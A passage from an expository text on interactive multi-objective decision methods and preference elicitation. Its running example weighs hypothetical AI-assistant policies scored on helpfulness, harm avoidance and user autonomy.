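The achievement function, by contrast, can select any Pareto optimal option if the decision maker sets the targets equal to that option's scores. The option then matches every target, so its lowest fraction is 0. Any option with different scores must be worse on at least one objective, because otherwise it would dominate the first, so its lowest fraction is negative. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the front, so it holds for curved fronts, fronts with gaps and short lists of policies.

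Wierzbicki shows that with the small sum added, the function can still reach every option whose trade-offs stay below 1 + 1/ρ, which is 101 when ρ is 0.01. It may miss an option if giving up one hundredth of the range on one objective would gain more than the full range on another, but few people would want such an option.

Wierzbicki concludes that the boss fully controls the organization, because the boss can get any nondominated plan by moving the targets, however the staff measures closeness or shares out the surplus. This is true if the boss keeps adjusting the targets, but the first proposal can depend a good deal on the staff's choices. If the decision maker asks for 80 on everything, the formula above selects D, whose largest shortfall is two thirds of the range, compared with three quarters for B. If the software measured shortfalls in raw points, it would select B, which is at most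 30 points short, while D is 40 points short on two objectives. Wierzbicki treats scaling as a technical matter and recommends scales with roughly equal ranges. But if the decision maker accepts the first reasonable proposal, the scaling determines which of two quite different assistants they get.

### Hopes and minimum levels

A single target per objective can't show whether a level is a hope or a necessity. Wierzbicki therefore allows two: an *aspiration level*, which would be good to achieve, and a *reservation level*, which the option should achieve if at all possible. The fraction for each objective becomes

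(score − reservation level) / (aspiration level − reservation level),

which is 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level. Different slopes apply outside this interval, so that the fraction keeps rising above the aspiration level and turns negative below the reservation level.

Suppose the decision maker hopes for (70, 80, 80) and would be unhappy with less than (40, 50, 40). A and D fall below the reservation level for harm avoidance, and C falls below the one for helpfulness. B meets all three reservation levels, with fractions of 0.5, 0.17 and 0.25, so the computer proposes B. Its lowest fraction is for harm avoidance, where it barely passes.

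The computer can still propose a policy that misses a reservation level. If the decision maker raised the one for harm avoidance to 60, no policy would satisfy all three, and the computer would propose B because it comes closest. This is useful if 60 was a rough idea of what is acceptable, but dangerous if it was a safety standard.

A minimum that nobody may trade away should be a constraint, which removes options before the formula compares the rest. Requiring at least 60 on harm avoidance leaves only policy C. Requiring 95 leaves no policy, and the software should report this instead of offering the one that comes closest. The fixed limits on accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that Kazeev and Phan demand can be written as constraints of this kind. Some interactive methods let the decision maker add limits along the way. In GUESS, they can set bounds on any objective before stating new targets.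 The light beam search, another method that Miettinen and colleagues describe, applies *veto thresholds* when the computer picks neighbouring options to show, so that good results on some objectives can't make up for a very poor result on another.

### Saying what should change

People often find it easier to criticize a proposal than to specify an ideal. In *classification* methods, the decision maker looks at the current option and says which objectives should improve and which may get worse.

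The step method, or STEM, is one of the oldest of these methods. It begins with a compromise close to the ideal point, with distance weighted according to each objective's range. In the example, this compromise is B. The decision maker then sorts the objectives into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and says how far each satisfactory one may fall. The computer keeps only the options that stay within these limits and are no worse than before on the unsatisfactory objectives. From these, it picks the one closest to the ideal on the unsatisfactory objectives alone.

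If the decision maker is unhappy with B's autonomy score and would let the other two scores fall to 40, only B and D remain, and the computer proposes D. If they would let the scores fall only to 45, D drops out and the computer proposes B again. Miettinen and colleagues point out that people have to guess how much they must give up before they know what they will gain in return.

NIMBUS, which Miettinen and others developed, makes the guessing less risky. The decision maker can put each objective into one of five classes:

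- improve it as far as possible
- improve it up to a stated level
- keep it at least where it is
- let it get worse, down to a stated limit
- let it change freely for now

At least one objective has to improve, and at least one must be allowed to get worse. Someone looking at B could ask for as much harm avoidance as possible, hold autonomy at 50 and let helpfulness fall to 30, and NIMBUS would then find C. It can run the same request through up to four formulas, so that the decision maker can compare several interpretations of it. They can also save options, return to earlier ones and ask for options between any two. A similar step in the example would be to use the average scores of A and C, (60, 60, 50), as a new target, which returns B.

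These methods suit a company that already has an assistant and a list of complaints about it. A complaint such as "It lectures people too much" translates fairly directly into a class for autonomy. Unlike a reference point, classification also stops people from asking for more of everything. But it ties each request to the current option, so someone who starts from B may never consider a very different policy.

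### Starting from the worst point

In the methods so far, moving from one Pareto optimal option to another always involves a loss. Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues (2015), in *E-NAUTILUS*, argue that this can keep people from reaching the option they would like best, since losses loom larger than gains and people can become anchored to wherever they start. The NAUTILUS methods avoid this by starting from the nadir point. The decision maker chooses the number of steps and a direction of improvement, and the computer finds a Pareto optimal option p in that direction. It then moves part of the way there:

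new point = current point + (p − current point) / (number of steps left).

No score ever falls. In the example, the starting point is (30, 30, 50). With five steps planned, the first one could lead to any of these points:

| First step towards | Scores shown | Policies still within reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | (42, 30, 50) | A, B |
| B | (35, 35, 50) | B, D |
| C | (30, 42, 50) | B, C |
| D | (32, 32, 58) | D |

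A policy is within reach if it is at least as good as the current point on every objective. The points along the way don't have to match any real policy, but at least one real policy is always within reach.

In the original NAUTILUS, the decision maker ranks the objectives by how urgently they need to improve, or divides 100 points among them, and the method then runs a new optimization at each step. This can take a long time when evaluating each option requires a slow simulation. E-NAUTILUS computes a large set of options beforehand, for instance with an evolutionary algorithm, so during the conversation it only has to show several possible next points, like those in the table, and the decision maker chooses one. Ruiz and colleagues demonstrated it on a plan to make the equipment of a 1,100-megawatt power plant more efficient, with three objectives: energy saved, money invested and the rate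 of return.

The trade-offs remain even when every step is a gain, though gaining may feel better than giving something up. A first step towards D adds eight points of autonomy and two points of everything else, but it rules out A, B and C unless the decision maker turns back. For this reason, E-NAUTILUS shows, next to each point, the best value that each objective can still reach. This matters especially for questions about values, because a series of small improvements could otherwise lead people to a policy whose drawbacks they never considered. The approach may help when people refuse to accept any loss on a value they defend and so won't move from a starting option they like. But a demonstration on one engineering problem can't show whether people who begin at a poor point end up with choices they endorse more.

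### Where targets mislead

Targets can be too low to rule anything out. If someone asks only for the nadir levels, (30, 30, 50), all four policies meet them, and the formula proposes D because it is the only policy that improves on every target. Someone who asks for the ideal, (90, 90, 90), also gets D, because its largest shortfall is five sixths of the range, while every other policy misses some target by the full range. Neither request contains any information about priorities, so the scaling determines the choice in both cases.

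A target that is too high on one objective can outweigh the others. Suppose engineers discover that they can't build D, but the decision maker doesn't know this and still asks for (40, 40, 80). A, B and C are now equally far from the autonomy target, so the ranking depends on the small sum, which puts A and C in a tie ahead of B, even though only B meets both of the other targets. If the decision maker knew that 50 was the most they could get on autonomy and lowered the target to match, the computer would propose B. Showing people the range of each objective before they set any targets, and updating it when options drop out, prevents this mistake.

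Small changes in the targets can also affect the result more than people expect. With targets of (40, 40, 50), B and D both qualify and the sum favours D. Raising the harm avoidance target by one point makes D miss it, and the proposal switches to B. Wierzbicki shows that small changes in the targets produce small changes in the result, except where the front is broken into separate pieces, and a list of four policies consists entirely of separate pieces. The switch also results partly from an assumption, which Ogryczak states openly, that the decision maker prefers any option that meets all the targets to any option that doesn't. This is reasonable for a legal standard but much less so for a round number that someone has just made up, where missing by one point may be worth it for 40 more points of autonomy.

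So targets work best when the levels mean something outside the formula, such as an error rate that a hospital already accepts or the conduct described at a point on a constructed scale. Targets also reveal less about a person's values than they seem to. A decision maker who asks for (60, 60, 50) and accepts B has chosen a policy, but has not said how many points of helpfulness they would give up for ten more points of autonomy, so the company will have to ask again if it later chooses between two new policies.

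## Asking for trade-offs

A more direct way to find out how much someone values a point of helpfulness is to ask what they would give up for it. Suppose an analyst asks a decision maker who is looking at policy B, and they answer that they would give up either 5 points of harm avoidance or 20 points of autonomy for 10 more points of helpfulness.

Each answer states a *trade-off rate*, which economists call a marginal rate of substitution. It is the ratio of two slopes of the value function V. If a small gain on objective i and a small loss on objective j leave the person exactly as satisfied as before, the two effects on V cancel:

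(∂V/∂fᵢ) Δfᵢ + (∂V/∂fⱼ) Δfⱼ = 0.

The amount of j that the person would give up per unit of i is therefore

−Δfⱼ / Δfᵢ = (∂V/∂fᵢ) / (∂V/∂fⱼ).

In a weighted sum, the slopes are the weights, so the rate is wᵢ/wⱼ at every point. Here a point of helpfulness is worth half a point of harm avoidance or two points of autonomy, so the weights are in the ratio 2:4:1. Scaled to add up to 1, they give A a score of 50.0, B 54.3, C 67.1 and D 47.1. Policy C scores highest by a wide margin, although the same person's targets of (60, 60, 50) led to B.

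### Steering a search with exchange rates

Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg (1972), in *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization*, designed a search method that uses such answers and illustrated it with the running of an academic department. At the current option, the decision maker states the trade-off rate between one reference objective and each of the others. The computer uses these rates as temporary weights to find the best option, then shows several points along the line from the current option towards it, which is taken as the direction of improvement. The decision maker picks one of these points, and the questions start again from there.

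The theory assumes that V is concave, meaning that the average of two options is worth at least the average of their values. Miettinen and colleagues find the theory convincing but the practice less promising. With k objectives, people have to state k − 1 accurate rates in every round, and some of the points they see may not be Pareto optimal.

With the surrogate worth trade-off method, people don't have to come up with a trade-off themselves. *The surrogate worth tradeoff method in static multiple objective problems* (Haimes and Freedman, 1975) credits the method to Haimes and Hall. In the interactive version, the computer calculates how much of one objective must be given up to improve another when moving along the Pareto front from the current option. The decision maker rates the desirability of this exchange from −10 to 10, where zero means it is exactly fair. When every rating is zero,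 no small move along the front would help, and the search can stop. But people may find it hard to use the scale consistently from round to round.

Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, need only a yes or a no. Their method is for linear problems, where some corner of the set of attainable scores always maximizes a weighted sum. The computer finds the best corner for some trial weights and offers exchanges that lead to neighbouring corners. If the decision maker accepts a move from y to z, the weights must satisfy

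Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) > 0,

and a refusal reverses the inequality. The computer then chooses new weights that agree with all the answers so far. Zionts and Wallenius proved that the procedure converges.

In the example, the search might start at C. Moving to A would add 60 points of helpfulness but lose 60 of harm avoidance, and a decision maker with weights of 2:4:1 refuses this trade. They also refuse to move to D, which would add 10 points of helpfulness and 40 of autonomy but lose 50 of harm avoidance. These two refusals are enough to settle on C, because no weighted sum can select B.

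### Questions from decision analysis

Decision analysts usually ask about trade-offs before they compare the real options. In the procedure that Keeney and Raiffa published in 1976, the decision maker compares imaginary options that differ on only two objectives. For example, if one policy scores (90, 30, 50) and another scores (30, x, 50), the analyst asks what value of x would make them equally good. The decision maker in the example would say 60, because they value 60 points of helpfulness as much as 30 points of harm avoidance. A similar question about autonomy completes the set of weights.

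*Swing weighting* starts from an imaginary policy at the nadir point, (30, 30, 50). The decision maker chooses the objective they would most like to raise to its best level, gives that improvement 100 points, and rates the other improvements in proportion. Harm avoidance would get 100, helpfulness 50 and autonomy about 17, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These weights differ from 2:4:1 because they apply to an objective's whole range rather than to a single point on its scale.

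The *even swaps* method (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 1998) needs no weights. The decision maker changes an option's score on one objective and names the change on another that would exactly compensate. If D's autonomy fell from 90 to 50, this decision maker would want 10 more points of harm avoidance, which turns D into (40, 50, 50). B dominates this version, so the decision maker can eliminate D. The remaining policies all score 50 on autonomy, so that objective no longer affects the choice. If helpfulness fell to 30, the decision maker would want 30 more points of harm avoidance for A and 12.5 more for B. A becomes (30, 60, 50) and B becomes (30, 67.5, 50). C dominates both, so it is the only policy left.

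In Thomas Saaty's *analytic hierarchy process*, which researchers have also applied to organ allocation, people compare the objectives themselves. They say how many times more important one is than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). If someone says harm avoidance is twice as important as helpfulness and four times as important as autonomy, then to be consistent they should say helpfulness is twice as important as autonomy. The analyst still asks about that pair, then calculates the weights that best fit all the answers. The questions are easy to understand, but they don't specify how much of each objective is at stake.

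### What an answer is worth

Three weights that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. An exact rate, such as 10w₁ = 5w₂, confines the point to a line across the triangle, and a second exact rate determines the point. A yes-or-no answer only rules out the part of the triangle on one side of a line. If the analyst knows that a point of helpfulness is worth between 0 and 2 points of harm avoidance, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions narrow the rate to an interval about 0.06 wide.

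The exact answer is also much harder to give. De Almeida and colleagues (2016), in *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models*, note that people have given inconsistent answers in experiments with Keeney and Raiffa's procedure, despite its strong theoretical basis. In their alternative, FITradeoff, people rank the weights and then say which of two imaginary options they prefer, without having to find the point where they like both equally. After each answer, the computer checks which real options could still be best, and stops when only one is left.

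*Evaluation of Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff Method Based on Numerical Simulation Experiments* tested this on 14.4 million artificial problems. Ranking the weights settled 5 percent of them and left at most five candidates in 81 percent. With three objectives, asking two more questions, the fewest the older procedure needs, settled 20 to 71 percent of problems, depending on how unequal the weights were, and asking six settled 71 to 92 percent. With 15 objectives, even 42 questions left many problems unsettled. The simulated answers contained no mistakes, so these figures measure how informative the questions are but not how well people would answer them.

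The answer often doesn't need to be precise. In the example, if the rate for autonomy stays the same, any answer below 10 points of harm avoidance for 10 of helpfulness makes C the best option, so the analyst doesn't need to ask the decision maker to choose between 5 and 6.

### A rate holds near the option where it was asked

The decision maker gave their rates while looking at B, where the assistant is already moderately helpful. They might give different rates at C, where it declines every risky request. Miettinen and colleagues point out that rates are the same everywhere only if the value function is linear.

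If V is concave and smooth at option x, then for any other option y,

V(y) ≤ V(x) + Σᵢ (∂V/∂fᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢ),

with the slopes measured at x. Local rates can therefore make a distant option look better than it is, but never worse. The rates at B suggest that C is better without proving it. If C still came out on top with rates stated at C, however, it really would be the best of the four.

So the analyst asks again at C. Suppose the decision maker says they would give up 20 points of harm avoidance for 10 of helpfulness, because an assistant that refuses so much is hardly worth having. Their exchange rate between harm avoidance and autonomy is unchanged. One value function that fits all these answers assigns 8 to each point of helpfulness up to a score of 50 and 2 to each point after that, 4 to each point of harm avoidance, and 1 to each point of autonomy.

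| Policy | Total with rates from B (2:4:1) | Total with rates from C (8:4:1) | Value function that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 890 | 650 |
| B | 380 | 710 | 680 |
| C | 470 | 650 | 650 |
| D | 330 | 570 | 570 |

The rates from B select C and the rates from C select A, even though the person likes B best. The method of Geoffrion and his co-authors can still reach B because the decision maker chooses how far to move. Starting from C, the rates point towards A, and B lies close to the midpoint, so the person will stop at B if shown all three. Even swaps lead to the same choice. This person would want 42.5 more points of harm avoidance to make up for lowering B's helpfulness to 30, and the resulting option, (30, 97.5, 50), dominates C.

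If the decision maker had instead repeated their original rates at C, that would have confirmed C, and the rates would have reflected what they wanted better than the targets did.

Methods that turn every answer into a permanent restriction on the weights have more trouble with changing trade-off rates. Ramesh, who extended the method of Zionts and Wallenius, notes that the restrictions eventually contradict one another if the value function is curved. The computer then has to drop some of them and loses the information in those answers.

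### How people answer

People adjust weights too little when the range of an objective changes. Suppose every remaining policy scored between 50 and 60 on harm avoidance. Going from the worst score to the best would then gain 10 points instead of 60, so the objective's swing weight, before rescaling, should fall to a sixth of what it was. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments in which people who directly rated the importance of objectives ignored such changes. People who answered swing or trade-off questions adjusted their weights, but not enough.

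Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compares results on an index of how far weights adjust to attribute ranges, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Fischer's figures were 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. The analytic hierarchy process has the same problem, as *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found it significantly less sensitive to ranges than swing or trade-off weighting.

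Monat shows how weighting can fail when a buyer chooses among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 because price matters to them. If the analyst stretches the $200 difference over the full scale without changing the weight, the cheapest car wins, even though the most expensive car is better on everything else. With the partial weight adjustment that Fischer found for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. With full adjustment, the most expensive car wins easily.

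Monat's remedy is to keep direct importance ratings but fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the person can realistically imagine, so the scale doesn't depend on which options are available. This would help a company whose list of policies keeps changing. But it depends on people having those same levels in mind when they judge importance. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, doubt that such ratings mean anything and say they refuse to give them.

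Exact rates are also less stable than rankings. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes experiments in which people could pay to avoid pain. They consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains, but the amount they would pay to avoid a particular pain depended heavily on the other pain on offer and on how much money they had been given. Someone might pay 20 pence for relief and then 40 pence for the same relief a few minutes later.

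The trade-offs people make also depend on their starting point. Morton and Fasolo recount an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people chose between two new jobs, one with a shorter commute and the other with more social contact. When the researchers changed the job people were told they already had, the share preferring one new job over the other fell from 70 to 33 percent, as people gave more weight to whatever they stood to lose.

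This makes a changed rate at C harder to interpret. The decision maker's rate may have changed because helpfulness is worth more when there is little of it, or because they dislike giving up whatever the current policy provides. The analyst can check by offering the same exchange in both directions. Someone with a stable preference for B will refuse to move from B to C and agree to move from C to B. If the decision maker refuses both moves, they are probably attached to whichever policy they start from.

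Small biases can also add up over a series of questions. In *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) found that the order of the swaps systematically changed which option people chose. They attribute this to loss aversion and to *scale compatibility*, a tendency to give extra weight to the objective whose units the answer is given in. An analyst who always asks for compensation in points of harm avoidance may therefore push the choice towards C. Fischer found that trade-off questions have a related bias. They gave the most important objective more weight than the other two methods did. Checking the result with swing weights would be worthwhile for a company that already puts safety first.

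### When people refuse to trade

Some people will not name a rate because they hold a *sacred value*, one they refuse on principle to exchange for ordinary goods such as money or convenience. Others refuse more because of the situation. Morton and Fasolo report that people can weigh objectives against each other if they have enough time and the choice does not stir strong emotions, but often fall back on simple rules that avoid trade-offs. An analyst should find out which kind of refusal it is before changing the method.

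A deeper objection is that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure, not just different units. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, call money and lives incommensurable and admit that there is "no magic formula" for trading them off, but still expect decision makers to do it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in making the stronger claim that values such as liberty and equality have no right weighting to discover.

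One reply is to give the protected value a fixed minimum and trade only above it. But people should see what that minimum sacrifices on other objectives. Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004), in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*, recall a water-management study in which slightly relaxing a limit on water quality led to acceptable plans at much lower cost.

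*Lexical priority* is stricter. It ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the others only to break ties. If harm avoidance comes first, C beats even an imaginary policy with scores of (90, 89, 90), because C is one point safer. Few people who say "safety first" would accept that. They may mean that safety has priority only until it reaches an adequate level. Someone who wants at least 50 on harm avoidance, and then as much helpfulness as possible, would choose B.

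A *partial order* leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose the decision maker can say only that 10 points of helpfulness are worth between 5 and 20 points of harm avoidance, and keeps the original rate for autonomy. The analyst then ranks one option above another only if it scores higher at every rate in that interval. A beats D throughout the interval, so the analyst drops D, but none of A, B and C beats another at every rate. At each rate, A or C scores higher than B, but B stays because neither does so across the whole interval. The decision maker can then compare these three policies without choosing an exact rate.

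Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem. Somebody still has to pick one option, whether by a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice, or human judgement in every case, which is impractical on a large scale. But a person can have reasons for choosing between A and C without committing to an exchange rate for later choices. A company choosing a general policy can also put the question to people once, with time for discussion. The objection is stronger when the assistant applies that policy to thousands of unforeseen requests, because it then has to resolve each new conflict between helpfulness and safety without asking anyone.

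## Asking for comparisons and rankings

People who cannot say how much helpfulness they would give up for a given gain in safety can often still say which of two assistants they prefer. A pairwise comparison requires only this choice, and the analyst then works out which value functions could explain it.

### Cutting the space of weights

Suppose for now that the value function is a weighted sum, with weights h, s and a for helpfulness, harm avoidance and autonomy that add up to 1. Each answer then rules out part of the triangle of possible weights, just as a yes-or-no trade-off question does. If the decision maker prefers C to A, then

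30h + 90s + 50a > 90h + 30s + 50a,

which simplifies to s > h and rules out half the triangle. If they also prefer C to D, 35 percent of the triangle remains, and C is the best policy everywhere in it.

*Cutting-plane* methods look for questions that rule out much of the remaining region whichever way the person answers. They find a central point of the region and ask about two options whose dividing line passes close to that point. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes methods that use the analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to the region's edges is largest. If each answer halves the region, ten answers leave about a thousandth of it.

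Comparing random pairs is much less efficient than choosing pairs carefully. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated judgements of 100 items, each with a hidden value. Their best method paired the items whose comparison was hardest to predict, and used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model, the usual approach in RLHF, needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

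### Asking only what the choice requires

A question that divides the region less evenly can be more useful. Suppose the decision maker has said only that they prefer C to A. Asking them to compare B and D would split the remaining weights 47 to 53, but would settle the choice of policy only if they picked B. Asking them to compare C and D would split the weights 70 to 30, but would settle the choice whichever they picked.

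*Minimax regret* methods concentrate on the choice. The maximum regret of option x is the most the decision maker could lose by accepting it:

MR(x) = max over w in W and over all options y of [S_w(y) − S_w(x)].

Here W is the set of weights that fit the answers so far, and S_w(x) is the weighted sum for option x with weights w. The computer recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret. The table shows how this works for a decision maker whose true weights are in the ratio 2:4:1 everywhere.

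| Answers so far | MR(A) | MR(B) | MR(C) | MR(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| B over D | 60 | 35 | 60 | 50 |
| B over D, C over B | 60 | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| B over D, C over B, C over A | 60 | 35 | 0 | 50 |

Before the first question, the computer recommends B. B is not the best policy under any weights, but it is never more than 40 points behind the best, while each of the others could be at least 50 points behind.

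*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes one way to choose a question, the *current solution strategy*. The computer asks the decision maker to compare the recommended option with the one that could beat it by the most. At first these are B and D, and the decision maker prefers B. A and C could now each beat B by 35 points, so the computer picks one of them, say C, to compare with B. The decision maker prefers C, which becomes the recommendation. A could still beat C by 10 points, so a third question asks which of those two the decision maker prefers.

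If a loss of 10 points is tolerable, the third question is unnecessary. According to *UCP-Networks* (2013), questioning can stop when the regret has fallen below a set threshold or when no remaining question would reduce it enough to be worth the effort of answering.

An analyst can reach low regret without knowing the weights. Suppose developers later build a policy with scores of (65, 65, 50). The analyst cannot tell from the three answers whether it beats C, and the maximum regret of staying with C rises from 0 to 5. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes more generally that a regret bound for one set of options need not hold for another, whereas a good estimate of the weights still applies. Minimax regret therefore suits a company choosing once from a fixed list, and cutting planes suit one that expects the list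 to change.

Both methods, in this simple form, treat every answer as certain, so one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) avoids this by giving every set of weights a probability. An answer makes some weights less likely without excluding them, and the computer minimizes expected regret instead of worst-case regret.

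### Answers that no weights can explain

Now take the decision maker from the previous section who values extra helpfulness less once the assistant is already fairly helpful. This person prefers B to both A and C. For a weighted sum, the two answers require

−35h + 25s > 0 and 25h − 35s > 0.

Adding the inequalities gives −10(h + s) > 0, which is impossible unless a weight is negative. The formula is too simple to represent what the decision maker wants, even though their answers don't contradict each other.

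Software that fits weights to the answers anyway can go badly wrong. Under a Bradley–Terry model, any weight on helpfulness or harm avoidance makes this pair of answers less likely, so the best fit puts all the weight on autonomy. The software would then recommend D, which the decision maker has never compared with anything.

An additive value function with diminishing returns fits both answers. For example, if each point of helpfulness or harm avoidance counts 2 up to a score of 55 and 1 after that, and each point of autonomy counts 1, then B gets 270, A and C get 255, and D gets 250.

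But other functions fit just as well. If each point of autonomy counts 2 instead of 1, B scores 320 and still beats A and C, at 305. But D now wins with 340. Picking either function would assume the answer to a question the decision maker hasn't been asked.

### Necessary and possible preferences

*Robust ordinal regression* keeps every additive value function that fits the answers. *Interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization driven by robust ordinal regression* (Branke, Greco and colleagues, 2010) defines two relations. Option x is *necessarily* at least as good as y if all of these functions rank x at least as high as y, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one does. In the example, B is necessarily better than A and C, while B and D are each possibly better than the other.

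The computer doesn't need to list the functions, of which there are infinitely many. It treats the value of each score that occurs as an unknown number. If the worst score on each objective has value 0, the two answers become

v_h(55) + v_s(55) > v_h(90) and v_h(55) + v_s(55) > v_s(90),

where v_h and v_s are the curves for helpfulness and harm avoidance. The computer adds the condition that no curve ever falls, then finds the smallest and largest possible values of V(B) − V(D). Because the smallest is negative and the largest is positive, the answers leave the matter open. Each calculation is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

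Before the first answer, an option is necessarily at least as good as another only if it has the same scores or dominates it. Each new answer can add necessary preferences and remove possible ones. Some of the added preferences concern options the decision maker has never seen. For example, if developers raised autonomy to 90 in both A and B, the new B would necessarily beat the new A, because the autonomy terms cancel. Branke et al. ask only about pairs with no necessary preference between them, such as B and D, so each answer adds information and cannot contradict earlier answers.

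In tests with an artificial decision maker inside an evolutionary algorithm called NEMO, this caution sometimes slowed learning. When the decision maker used a weighted sum, a model restricted to weighted sums learned faster than the general additive model, even when the additive model received ten times as many answers. In another test, the decision maker judged options by their worst weighted objective, and no weighted sum could select the middle of the front. The restricted model improved quickly at first but then drifted to a corner of the front, while the additive model found the right area. These averages come from only four runs each, but they agree with the algebra above.

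### When objectives interact

Additive functions, too, cannot represent some preferences, such as those of the person described earlier who preferred scores of 70 on helpfulness and 40 on harm avoidance to scores of 50 on helpfulness and 60 on harm avoidance when autonomy was 90, but not when autonomy was 50.

The *Choquet integral* can, because it gives a weight to every set of objectives as well as to each one alone. Branke, Corrente and colleagues (2015), in *Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization with Choquet Integral Preference Model*, illustrate it with school subjects. Mathematics and physics each have a weight of 0.45, but the pair has only 0.5, because students who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Literature has 0.3, and together with mathematics it has 0.9, more than the sum of the two, which rewards an all-round student. To calculate the integral, one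 sorts the scores from lowest to highest, multiplies each rise by the weight of the set of objectives that reach at least that level, and adds the results:

Σᵢ [f₍ᵢ₎ − f₍ᵢ₋₁₎] × μ(objectives scoring at least f₍ᵢ₎), with f₍₀₎ = 0.

Here f₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score and μ is the weight of a set. If only pairs of objectives interact, this reduces to a weighted sum plus a term for each pair, which depends on the lower of its two scores. One such formula for the company is

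0.2 × helpfulness + 0.3 × harm avoidance + 0.2 × autonomy + 0.3 × min(helpfulness, autonomy).

The last term means that helpfulness counts for more when users keep control. With autonomy at 90, the more helpful policy scores 65 and the safer one 61, but with autonomy at 50, the safer one leads by 53 to 51. The same formula ranks B first among the original four, with a score of 52.5, followed by A and C with 52 each and D with 50. A negative weight on a pair could also correct for double counting, for example when the company adds "thoroughness" alongside helpfulness.

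Taking the lower of two scores makes sense only if the scales are comparable, so that 50 on helpfulness is about as good as 50 on autonomy. The number of weights also grows fast. Ten objectives need more than a thousand weights in the full version and 55 in the pairwise version. The 2015 method therefore starts with a weighted sum and switches to the pairwise Choquet integral only when no weighted sum fits the answers. In the example, it would switch after the second answer. In a simulated problem with five objectives, starting with the weighted sum worked better, and so did stopping at the pairwise version. *RIGA* (2023) explains that regret methods also work here because the Choquet integral is linear in its weights, though not in the scores.

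### Comparing two or ranking several

A *Gaussian process* can model a person's preferences without a formula chosen in advance. It is a probability distribution over functions that gives every objective vector an expected value and a margin of uncertainty, and it assumes that similar vectors have similar values. Each answer shifts the expected values and reduces the uncertainty near the options the person was asked about. The computer then proposes the option with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which its value might exceed that of the best option so far. This favours options whose value is expected to be high or is still uncertain.

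*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) used such a model to test different kinds of questions. In the pairwise version, the person compares the winner of each comparison with a new option. In the ranking version, they place each new option in a growing list, and in the clustering version they pick a favourite and sort the rest into groups. To build in the assumption that higher scores are better, the researchers started the model with equal weights, dropped the equal weights after five questions, and added artificial comparisons in which every option beat the nadir point and lost to the ideal point.

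With simulated users and five objectives, pairwise questions did worst and ranking generally did best, though its lead over clustering was not significant when answers contained many errors. A ranking shows the order of all the options so far, while pairwise comparisons reveal little about the order of the options that lost. But the researchers counted each new option as one question, even though a person may have to make several comparisons to place it in a list.

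The human test took this effort into account by giving fifty crowd workers one minute for each type of question. The workers compared job offers that differed in salary, days working from home and length of probation. They answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and reached similar utility with all three types. Ranking was the most popular and clustering the least, although more people felt that the program understood them when it asked pairwise questions. The workers applied preferences from a description of an imaginary person, so the study shows how well people can communicate preferences they already have, but not how they form their own.

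Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the tool on a real problem with 75 Pareto optimal traffic-light settings and 11 objectives. One expert looked at 22 options with pairwise questions and 8 with ranking, and the other looked at 20 and 12. Both preferred ranking because it made options easier to compare. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when answering pairwise questions. Ranking wasn't clearly faster, since each expert took longer on the method they used first. Two people are too few to show that ranking gives more reliable results, but they did make their own choices and decide when to stop.

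### Ratings and strength of preference

More recent studies compare relative questions with ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of each. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Comparisons alone also could not show whether the best painting in a group was good or merely better than the rest, so the researchers judged that from ratings on which the experts largely agreed.

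Ratings can also save effort. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary option that is just acceptable, so one model can learn from both ratings and comparisons. In its simulations, using both worked better than using either alone when the order of the top options mattered most. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) similarly finds, also in simulations, that thumbs-up ratings can roughly sort a large pool and comparisons can then separate the leading candidates. A company with hundreds of draft policies could rate them all first, then compare the best ones.

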